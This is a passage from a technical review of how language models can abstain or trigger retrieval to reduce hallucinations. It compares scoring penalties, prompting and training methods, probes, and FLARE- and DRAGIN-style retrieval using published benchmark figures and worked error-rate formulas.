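which is positive only if p is above 75%. To make any other confidence level τ the break-even point, the penalty has to be τ / (1 − τ). Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt penalties, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

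The probe's value on SimpleQA also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Llama-3.3-70B scores 212 − 549k without the probe and 96 − 95k with it. The probe improves the score when k is above about 0.26, but when k is above about 1, refusing every question scores higher still. With the 3-point penalty, the model would score −1,435 without the probe and −189 with it, while a system that never answers would score 0. In a field where a mistake does much more harm than a correct answer does good, an operator would therefore need a threshold below 0.5, which would make the system refuse even more often.

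Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The paper proves that guessing maximises the usual scores, but it doesn't measure how many of today's hallucinations result from this.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that better benchmarks can't solve the problem, because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks grounding. On this view, a model that learns to write "I don't know" in certain contexts is only copying another pattern from its training data. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes use the model's hidden states to separate invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. A weaker form seems right. The information is imperfect, so even a model with ideal incentives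 would decline some questions it could have answered and get others wrong.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The easiest way to change a model's incentives is to state them in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, announces a payoff for each outcome (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess, which showed whether abstaining had prevented an error.

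The researchers compared the I-CALM prompt with two simpler methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. One method tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The other uses outside software to withhold the answers with the lowest stated confidence, with the threshold set so that the share of questions answered matches I-CALM's. Without any of these methods, the three models answered at least 96% of the questions and got between 44% and 68% of those answers wrong.

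| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among given answers | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 53% |
| | Confidence threshold | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 18% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 32.5% | 47% | 16% |
| | Confidence threshold | 71% | 33.0% | 48% | 15% |
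| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 99% |
| | Confidence threshold | 45% | 57.1% | 64% | 36% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 69% | 20% |

The plain instruction's effect varies widely by model. It hardly differs from the other methods on Gemini, makes GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers, and stops Llama-3-8B from answering almost anything. I-CALM avoids these extremes, but its advantage over the outside threshold depends on the model. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in the gap between the last two columns. Nearly all of this improvement comes from Llama-3-8B, where the gap grew by 78%. It grew by 16% for Gemini and shrank by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

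Under the announced payoffs, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only if p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 70% sure. A well-calibrated model that followed this rule would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. All three models had higher error rates than that, so they were overconfident, did not fully account for the payoffs, or both.

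Results with more extreme payoffs suggest that the models do not calculate expected values. The next table shows results for GPT-5 mini, apparently tested without the five principles, which would explain why the first row differs from the result above.

| Payoffs: correct, wrong, abstain | Confidence at which answering pays | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
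| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never | 78% | 32% |

Making the penalty for a mistake a hundred times as large had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers when it should have given none. An operator can use such a prompt to make a model more or less cautious, but can't expect the model to apply the stated numbers.

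Instructions to abstain seem to work better when the prompt itself shows whether there is enough evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that, in a small test with 50 items, such an instruction reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated on 6% of the items.

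Explicitly offering code-writing models the option to abstain may have little effect. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident. The prompt set a high penalty for mistakes and none for "I don't know". One task asked for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. The researchers saw the same tendency in all four models but gave only this example and no rates, so the size of the problem is unknown.

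Rathnasuriya and Yang tested an outside rule that kept only the programs with the highest average token probability, and it did not reliably help these models either. On the basic Python tasks in MBPP+, keeping the top tenth raised CodeLlama's pass rate from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many software libraries, the top tenth for CodeLlama and for QwenCoder each contained 114 programs, and none of them passed. A random tenth would have included about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. Abstaining on the programs with lower probability would therefore have reduced both models' pass rates on BigCodeBench.

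### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Comparing such a model with an outside detector is difficult because each may answer a different share of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, against 72%. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to decline.

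The researchers therefore set the outside detector's threshold so that its coverage, c, matched the trained model's. If e is the original model's base rate of errors, the error rate among the given answers is

e/c − G − (1 − c)/c × (flag precision)

Here flag precision is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. G is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of answers given. G is zero for an outside detector because the detector can withhold answers but not change them.

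Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and an outside detector withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 160 errors, or 22.9%. A trained model that declines questions equally well but also corrects 35 errors has 125 left, or 17.9%. The trained model has a lower error rate even though it is no better at abstaining.

Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models would have got 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined wrong. The figure was 84.6% when semantic entropy was used as an external check on the original models, and 59.5% when average token probability was used instead. TruthRL's remaining advantage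 came from answering more questions correctly.

That result suggests the simpler approach of training the model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a detector. The table shows the error rate among given answers, averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations. Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained model named in that row. R-Tuning teaches the model to write "I don't know" for training questions it gets wrong. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that varies the reward for abstaining.

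| Abstention training | That model's own error rate | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even a probe on the unmodified model beats R-Tuning and UCPO. The recipe beats TruthRL by only 1.5 points on average across three versions with different rewards, and that lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, the recipe's error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. An operator can move an outside detector's threshold at any time, while a trained model's coverage is largely fixed. This flexibility is therefore a stronger reason to use an outside detector than any reduction in errors.

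Changing the reward for abstaining during training had little effect on coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Under TruthRL, a model that maximised its expected reward would answer whenever p − (1 − p) exceeded the reward for abstaining, where p is the probability that its answer is correct. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should therefore produce models that answer when their confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine settings, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 increased coverage from 38.2% to 45.5%, when it should have reduced it.

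These results complicate the incentive argument because the models hardly responded to the differences between the three reward schemes, which closely resemble the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes this to how this kind of training unfolds rather than to the incentives. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, changing the abstention reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

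In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made two error detectors for Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities and semantic entropy, much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe retrained on the new model's hidden states kept most of its detection accuracy.

### Noticing that information is missing and answering anyway

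A model may abstain too rarely even when it notes the problem in its reasoning. If someone asks how far a train travels in three hours but leaves out its speed, a reasoning model may write that the speed is missing, assume 60 miles per hour, and answer 180 miles. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They used a language model to check whether each reasoning trace mentioned the missing information, then compared the result with the final answer. Their questions came from mathematics, history, science and medicine.

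| Model and method | Missing information mentioned | Final answer abstains | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| with a prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| with a prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
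| with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

Both original models mentioned the problem in about half of the cases but answered most of those questions anyway. Judge-Then-Solve trains the model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict is no. The training nearly eliminated the gap between the first two columns and cut the average response to incomplete questions from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350.

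The gain from training over a simple prompt varies by model. For DeepSeek, training raised correct abstention by 36 points, but the model also declined 7 points more of the answerable questions. For Qwen, the increases were less than 7 points and about 4 points, respectively. An operator who receives mostly complete questions might reasonably prefer the prompt.

A rule outside the model that refused whenever the reasoning trace mentioned missing information would have raised the original DeepSeek model's abstention rate from about 19% to 45% without any training. Gu and colleagues did not report how often traces mention missing information when the question is complete, so the rule's false positive rate is unknown.

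*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap before the model writes its first word. The researchers studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no known answer or whose accompanying text lacks the answer. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The researchers took the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal, such as the first token of "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering.

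This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions were answerable. Yet the difference was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, and for up to 41% in one model. Parts of the network in the earlier layers shifted the output towards answering, and parts in the later layers counteracted this too weakly. Strengthening the later parts, even a thousandfold, left the number of unsupported answers almost unchanged. A small classifier that read the activity of all these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often on average and cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5.

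In these experiments, the model's internal states contain more information about when to abstain than its answers reflect. That supports using a detector even on models that can decline by themselves. But recognising an unanswerable question is a different task from recognising a wrong date in the answer to an ordinary question, so a detector for one may miss the other.

### How people respond to refusals and hedges

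A commentator in Live Science objects to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, predicting that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. This is an opinion, not a measurement, and the share of refusals would depend heavily on what people ask and whether the system can search. Still, the probe led to refusals on 81% of SimpleQA questions, which most users probably wouldn't tolerate.

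Hedging is a milder option because users still see the answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

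Showing the answers the probe flagged with a hedge, instead of withholding them, would have given Llama-3.3-70B's users 116 correct answers and 454 wrong ones. Only about one in five was right, so a vague "I'm not sure" would understate the risk. A hedge is more useful when flag precision is moderate and the user can easily check the answer.

### Who gets refused

Some groups of users get more refusals than others. Suppose a model gets 10% of one group's questions wrong and 40% of another's, perhaps because the training text contains less about the second group's country. For both groups, the detector flags 72% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the system abstains whenever an answer is flagged, it refuses about 16% of the first group's questions and 35% of the second's.

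| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention | 10% | 40% |
| Questions refused | 16% | 35% |
| Errors among given answers | 3.3% | 17.2% |

Both groups receive more reliable answers than before. But the second group gets twice as many refusals, and its error rate is now five times the first group's, up from four times.

The outcome can be worse if the detector works less well for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers on five image and text datasets. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell. This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as recognising waterbirds partly by the water behind them. It may then be confidently wrong about a waterbird photographed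 on land. Withholding the uncertain cases then removes more correct answers than errors from that group.

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" shows that, for a classifier with two labels and under certain conditions on the confidence scores, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Abstention helped every group when the models were trained to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention.

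Those classifiers were not language models, but Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar gap between subjects. The table uses TruthRL with a reward of 0 for abstaining. PopQA has more questions about obscure subjects than TriviaQA does.

| Model | TriviaQA questions answered | Errors among those answers | PopQA questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
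| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 15% | 20% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 11% | 43% | 28% |

People who ask about obscure subjects would get far more refusals, and the answers they got would be wrong about twice as often. Zong and colleagues found that their prompt reduced the error rate among given answers for both well-known and obscure subjects in PopQA, and reduced it more for the obscure ones. More caution can therefore make answers about obscure subjects more reliable, but people who ask about them still get fewer answers unless the system can look up the facts.

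## When does a flag that triggers retrieval correct the error?

Unlike abstaining, triggered retrieval can turn an error into a correct answer. This only works if the detector flags the error, the search finds a document that contains the answer, and the model uses that document when it rewrites the text. A poor document may also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### From draft to rewrite

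Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, described an early version of the loop called FLARE, which works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence and moves on.
3. If any token falls below the threshold, the system turns the draft into a search query.
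4. The system places the documents it finds in front of the user's question.
5. The model writes the sentence again with the documents in view, and the loop continues with the next sentence.

The third step needs care because the draft may contain the error that the search is meant to correct. Suppose the model drafts that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when the right answer is the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence favours pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore either deletes the improbable tokens from the query or has a second model write a question about them, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well. In the legal draft, deleting the invented name *Varghese* would leave a query about courts letting such claims go forward, which could retrieve real decisions.

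Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. The model gave the exact answer to 48.8% of the questions when the search query was its draft of the next sentence, compared with 39.0% when the query was the previous sentence. Deleting improbable tokens from the draft before searching raised the 48.8% to 51.0%.

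### What DRAGIN changed

An improbable token may be a harmless choice of wording, so FLARE can search when nothing is wrong. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, gave each token a score that also reflects how much it matters:

score = H × a × s

DRAGIN scores a token by multiplying three factors. H is the token's entropy, a is the largest share of attention that any later token gives it, and s is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words. In an invented example, a name with an entropy of 2.0 and an attention of 0.4 would score 0.8, while "the" would score 0 however uncertain the model was. Since a depends on later tokens, the model has to write slightly past a token before DRAGIN can score it.

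| | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | any token with a low probability | a token with high entropy that later tokens draw on, ignoring function words |
| Query | the drafted sentence without its improbable tokens, or a question about them | the earlier words, anywhere in the text, that the flagged token draws on most |
| Text that the model rewrites | the drafted sentence | everything from the flagged token onward |
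| Access needed | token probabilities | full token probabilities and attention weights |

Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN's trigger and query separately on Llama-2-13B. When every system used the same kind of query, the model gave exact answers to 18.7% of questions on IIRC, a reading comprehension set, with DRAGIN's trigger, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence, and 12.8% with FLARE's trigger. When the trigger was the same, it gave exact answers to 31.4% of HotpotQA questions with DRAGIN's query and 26.2% with FLARE's. Replacing FLARE's query with DRAGIN's therefore helped about as much as replacing its trigger.

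FLARE worked less well with other models than in its original tests. In those tests, by Jiang and colleagues, it scored 51.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 39.4% for a single search using the user's question. With Llama-2-13B on the same dataset, FLARE scored 22.4%, a single search 24.5%, and DRAGIN 30.4%. On IIRC, however, DRAGIN scored 18.5%, compared with 19.6% for a single search.

### The error rate after retrieval

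Let r be the chance that a flagged wrong answer is still wrong after retrieval, and b the chance that retrieval spoils a correct answer. The wrong answers that remain are the unflagged errors, the flagged errors that stay wrong, and the flagged correct answers that retrieval spoils:

error rate = e(1 − t) + etr + (1 − e)fb

If the system searches for every question, every wrong answer gets a second chance and every correct answer runs the risk:

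error rate = er + (1 − e)b

Take a base rate of 20%, t = 0.72 and f = 0.10, with r = 0.4 and b = 0.05 as purely illustrative values. Triggered retrieval then gives

0.2 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.056 + 0.0576 + 0.004 = 11.8%

Searching every time gives an error rate of 0.08 + 0.04 = 12.0%. The two error rates are almost the same, but the triggered system searches for only 22% of the questions. Nearly half of its remaining errors are answers the detector never flagged.

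The comparison changes with the base rate.

| Base rate | Questions searched with a trigger | Error rate, triggered | Error rate, searching every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 22% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 41% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

At a base rate of 5%, searching every time leaves users worse off than never searching, because it spoils more correct answers than it repairs wrong ones. At 50%, searching every time is clearly better. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the trigger gives fewer errors when

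b > (1 − r) × e(1 − t) / [(1 − e)(1 − f)]

The fraction on the right is the odds of error among unflagged answers. In the 20% example, the right side is 4.7%, just under the assumed b of 5%.

Both formulas assume that r and b are the same for flagged and unflagged answers. This is probably too simple, because high-confidence answers may be harder to change, whether they are right or wrong.

### Measured repairs and measured harm

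Papers usually report accuracy with and without search, which shows only the net effect of the answers search corrects and the answers it makes wrong. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) reports enough data to separate the two. The study tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six datasets, once without passages and once with up to five. It scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

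The average F1 was 0.401 without search and 0.467 with it. Picking the better of the two answers to each question would have given 0.523. Search therefore added 0.122 on the questions where it helped and took away 0.056 on those where it hurt. Treating F1 as if it were the share of correct answers gives

r ≈ 1 − 0.122 / 0.599 ≈ 0.80

b ≈ 0.056 / 0.401 ≈ 0.14

Both are much worse than the illustrative values. In the example with a base rate of 20%, triggered retrieval would leave an error rate of 18.2%, and searching every time would raise errors to 27.2%. These estimates are pessimistic for a product with a good search engine, because the retrieval used simple word matching over a small collection of passages. Some of the differences between the two answers are also due to chance rather than the documents. But the estimates show that b can be too large to ignore even with recent models.

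Search does the most harm where a model already answers well. On TriviaQA, it lowered Gemini's F1 from 0.756 to 0.742 and Claude's from 0.606 to 0.599. On SQuAD, whose questions ask about details in particular passages, search raised Gemini's F1 from 0.219 to 0.458.

### Plain uncertainty scores against purpose-built systems

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight purpose-built systems with 27 plain uncertainty scores. The plain scores trigger at most one search, with the user's question as the query. All the methods used Llama-3.1-8B and Wikipedia, and were tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in three of the datasets mostly require a single fact, while those in the other three require combining several. The table gives averages calculated from the published results. IRCoT, which uses no error flag,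 searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer.

| Method | Accuracy, one fact | Accuracy, several facts | Searches per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searching | 41.9% | 23.7% | 0 | 1 |
| Searching once, every time | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Highest token entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
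| IRCoT | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.3 | 3.4 |

On questions about a single fact, the entropy trigger was the most accurate method in the table and made far fewer calls than DRAGIN. The benefit of searching selectively was clearest on TriviaQA, where never searching gave 63.6% accuracy, searching every time gave 61.0%, and the entropy trigger gave 65.0% while searching for 22% of the questions. The entropy results may be slightly too high, because the researchers trained several classifiers to turn each score into a decision and reported only the best one.

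For questions that combine several facts, the entropy trigger searched 98% of the time, so it did no better than searching every time. DRAGIN gained more than four points, but IRCoT gained just as much without a flag. The advantage seems to come from searching repeatedly with new queries, since the second fact often depends on the first. On these datasets, DRAGIN's trigger was also no better than chance at predicting whether the model would get the question wrong without retrieval (AUROC 0.46 to 0.51).

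A trigger can rank errors fairly well and still lead to worse answers if the rest of the retrieval loop is weak. SeaKR's trigger, which uses the model's internal states, reached an AUROC of 0.64 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, slightly ahead of the entropy score's 0.62. Yet SeaKR's accuracy there was 40.6%, below the 44.6% that the model achieved without searching.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the systems tended to search more often. An operator who reuses a trigger on new questions may therefore notice higher search costs before noticing a drop in accuracy.

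### Better triggers or better searches

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, built DTR, a system that changes both the decision to search and the search itself. DTR triggers a search when the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a first answer passes a threshold. The model then writes a short passage that might answer the question. The system searches once with the question and once with the passage, and keeps the three documents that best match both.

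The table gives the average share of exact answers on five datasets, with the same low threshold wherever there is a trigger.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never searching | 22.8% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary search, every time | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary search, with the trigger | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Double search, every time | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| Double search, with the trigger (full DTR) | 37.9% | 40.3% |

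For the 7B model, the trigger adds at most 0.2 points, while the double search adds about two points. For the 72B model, the trigger adds 0.4 to 0.8 points. The trigger probably helps the larger model more because that model answers more questions correctly from memory, and an unnecessary search can turn those correct answers into wrong ones.

The full system ran searches on 92% of questions with the smaller model and 84% with the larger one. A higher threshold cut the larger model's share to 75% and raised its accuracy slightly, to 40.5%. But each flagged question needs two searches and an extra passage of text. At 75%, the system therefore runs about 1.5 searches per question, which is more than the ordinary system runs, even though fewer questions trigger a search.

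Chen and colleagues give a simple rule for when to search. Let P_ret be the chance that the search finds the right documents, P_gen the chance that the model then answers correctly, and P_param the chance that it answers correctly from memory. The system should search if

P_ret × P_gen > P_param

If the search succeeds 62% of the time and the model uses good documents correctly 80% of the time, the left side is about 0.50. The system should search only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right without searching. The rule is too strict because it assumes that the model always fails when the documents are wrong, but a model can sometimes ignore them. Still, the rule explains a pattern in the researchers' data, where searching lowered accuracy on the questions with the least uncertainty and helped more as uncertainty rose.

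### Models that decide when to search

A developer can have the model signal when it needs a search instead of attaching a detector. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues showed a GPT-3.5 model examples of search requests written mid-text. It scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for the version with an outside trigger. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether it needed outside information. It answered yes for 0.1% of the questions, although it could answer fewer than a quarter of them correctly without retrieval. The 72B model answered yes for 51%.

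Training can change this. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a model to state its confidence after answering and another to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. For the marker, a correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, the marker pays off when

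3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which holds when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. In one test, the trigger built on this marker sent 88% of wrong answers to search, and the published figures imply that it also sent about 25% of correct ones.

| Method | Exact answers | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Never searching | 25.9% | 0% |
| Searching every time | 28.4% | 100% |
| FLARE | 20.8% | 99% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 77% |
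| Model trained to state its confidence | 41.6% | 48% |
| Model trained to write a marker | 40.9% | 61% |

Much of the gain that Guo, Gu and colleagues credit to better control signals probably comes from better answers. On Natural Questions, the original model got 29.2% right without search. The version trained to state its confidence got 52.4% right while searching for only 25% of the questions. If training had improved only the trigger, at least 93% of those searches would have had to correct a wrong answer. The original model got 25.4% right when it searched for every question, so a success rate that high is implausible.

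Reasoning models may write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens before answering and need a fact only halfway through. A trigger that reacts to single tokens would fire at many points that don't matter, and it needs token probabilities, which some companies don't reveal. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) instead use a small network to decide whether to search at the end of each reasoning step, which averages 127 tokens. The decision is based on a score that combines the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether sampled continuations agree. The network's training reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus penalties for searches and delay.

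On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts, this system reached an F1 of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT reached 65.4% with 3.4. Learning when to search worked better here than searching at fixed intervals, unlike in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The paper also describes Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model itself to search while it reasons.

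Sah and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea on closed models. Each model gave an answer and a confidence, and the system searched if the confidence was below a threshold. The average F1 was 0.483, against 0.467 for searching every time. However, the difference was statistically significant in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and one of those favoured searching every time.

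The details give another reason for doubt. GPT-5.5 almost never stated full confidence, so the system searched for 98.5% of its questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA it searched for all of them and still scored 0.015 higher than the policy of searching every time. Selective searching can't explain that difference, which may come from chance or from small differences between the two procedures. When Sah and colleagues recombined the stored answers so that only the choice of questions differed, Gemini scored 0.500 while searching 63% of the time, the same as its average for searching every time. The more secure finding is therefore that the trigger saved over a third of Gemini's searches without lowering its accuracy.

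### Where the loop fails

Confident errors go unflagged, so they never trigger retrieval. In the worked example, 5.6% of answers would still be wrong even if retrieval corrected every flagged error and made no correct answer wrong. Unflagged errors can also cause problems later, because FLARE and DRAGIN keep all the text before the flagged point. A mistake in the first sentence can end up in the query for the third.

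A detector also predicts whether an answer is wrong, but the decision to search should depend on whether a search would improve it. The two differ when the documents don't contain the answer. In the test by Sah and colleagues, search improved about 35% of the answers, and the models' stated uncertainty predicted which ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. It still did better than sending the same number of questions to search at random, which would have given an F1 of 0.459.

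Searches often miss the right document. In tests by Chen and colleagues on HotpotQA, the top three results of an ordinary search contained 62% of the relevant documents. Methods that add model-written text to the query lowered this to 50–54%, presumably because the added text contained errors. Using the question and the generated passage as separate queries reached 63%.

Documents can mislead even when they are on the right topic. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model answered a simple comparison question correctly from memory, then got it wrong after reading irrelevant passages. An outdated document may be worse, because it looks like good evidence. In the legal draft, the search might return a real decision that a higher court has since overturned, and the model would accurately cite it for a rule that no longer holds.

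The model may also ignore what the search found. A search can supply missing knowledge, but it can also create conflict between sources, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate problem. The paper notes that standard uncertainty scores may fail to rise when the evidence contradicts the answer. Running the same detector again on the rewritten answer may therefore give little warning. Agnimo and colleagues found that many uncertainty scores are close to useless for answers written from supplied documents. A probe trained to compare the answer with the documents is better for this second check.

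The second check needs its own threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a model that grades other models' answers. The model searches the web only when its first verdict is uncertain, and a second threshold applies to the verdict it reaches with the search results. Another version in the paper uses a Bonferroni correction for every pair of thresholds tried. With 50 candidates for each threshold, certifying an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence would take 211 error-free answers.

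### Delay and computing cost

A triggered system writes a draft, searches, and writes again, so flagged questions take longer than they would in a system that always searches, which can do so before writing. Jiang and colleagues warn that a simple version of FLARE also has to reprocess the earlier text after each search. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured 2.1 seconds per search with a simple design and 0.66 seconds after compressing documents and fetching some in advance. At those speeds, 3.4 searches with the simple design would add about 7 seconds, and 1.8 searches with the faster design would add about 1.2 seconds.

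Triggering doesn't always save computation either. Sah and colleagues found that their system retrieved 20% fewer passages than one that always searches but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a first answer with a stated confidence. Their figures allow a rough estimate of when a trigger pays off. An answer without documents took 529 tokens, and one with documents took 1,202. If the detector itself costs nothing, as with a probe on hidden states, and s is the share of questions flagged, the triggered system saves tokens only when

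529 + 1,202s < 1,202

Retrieving only on flagged questions saves tokens when s, the share of questions searched, is below 56%. In the worked example s is 22%, so the average would be about 800 tokens, a saving of a third. GPT-5.5 could not have saved any tokens, because 98.5% of its questions were searched.

### When to search every time

Searching every time works better when searches rarely spoil a correct answer. If b were 1% instead of 5% in the worked example, searching every time would leave an error rate of 8.8%, compared with 11.4% for searching only when the flag fires. The operator would run about 29 extra searches for each additional error avoided. That is worthwhile if each search costs a fraction of a cent and a mistake could lose a client's case, but perhaps not if users are waiting for casual answers.

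It also makes sense when the base rate is high or the detector is weak. Questions about last week's news or a company's private files are the clearest case, because the model can't have learned the answers in training and its confidence is little guide to whether it is right. The system can recognise many such questions before the model writes anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* mentions the similarly simple rule of searching when the question concerns a little-known person or thing.

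An operator can set different retrieval rules for different parts of an answer. For general knowledge that the model usually gets right, the TriviaQA results favour retrieving only when a flag fires. In a legal brief, the assistant should look up every case name, flagged or not, because an invented case like *Varghese* would otherwise go into the brief whenever the model was confident in it. Looking up a name in a complete case-law database is quick and would seldom cast doubt on a real decision.

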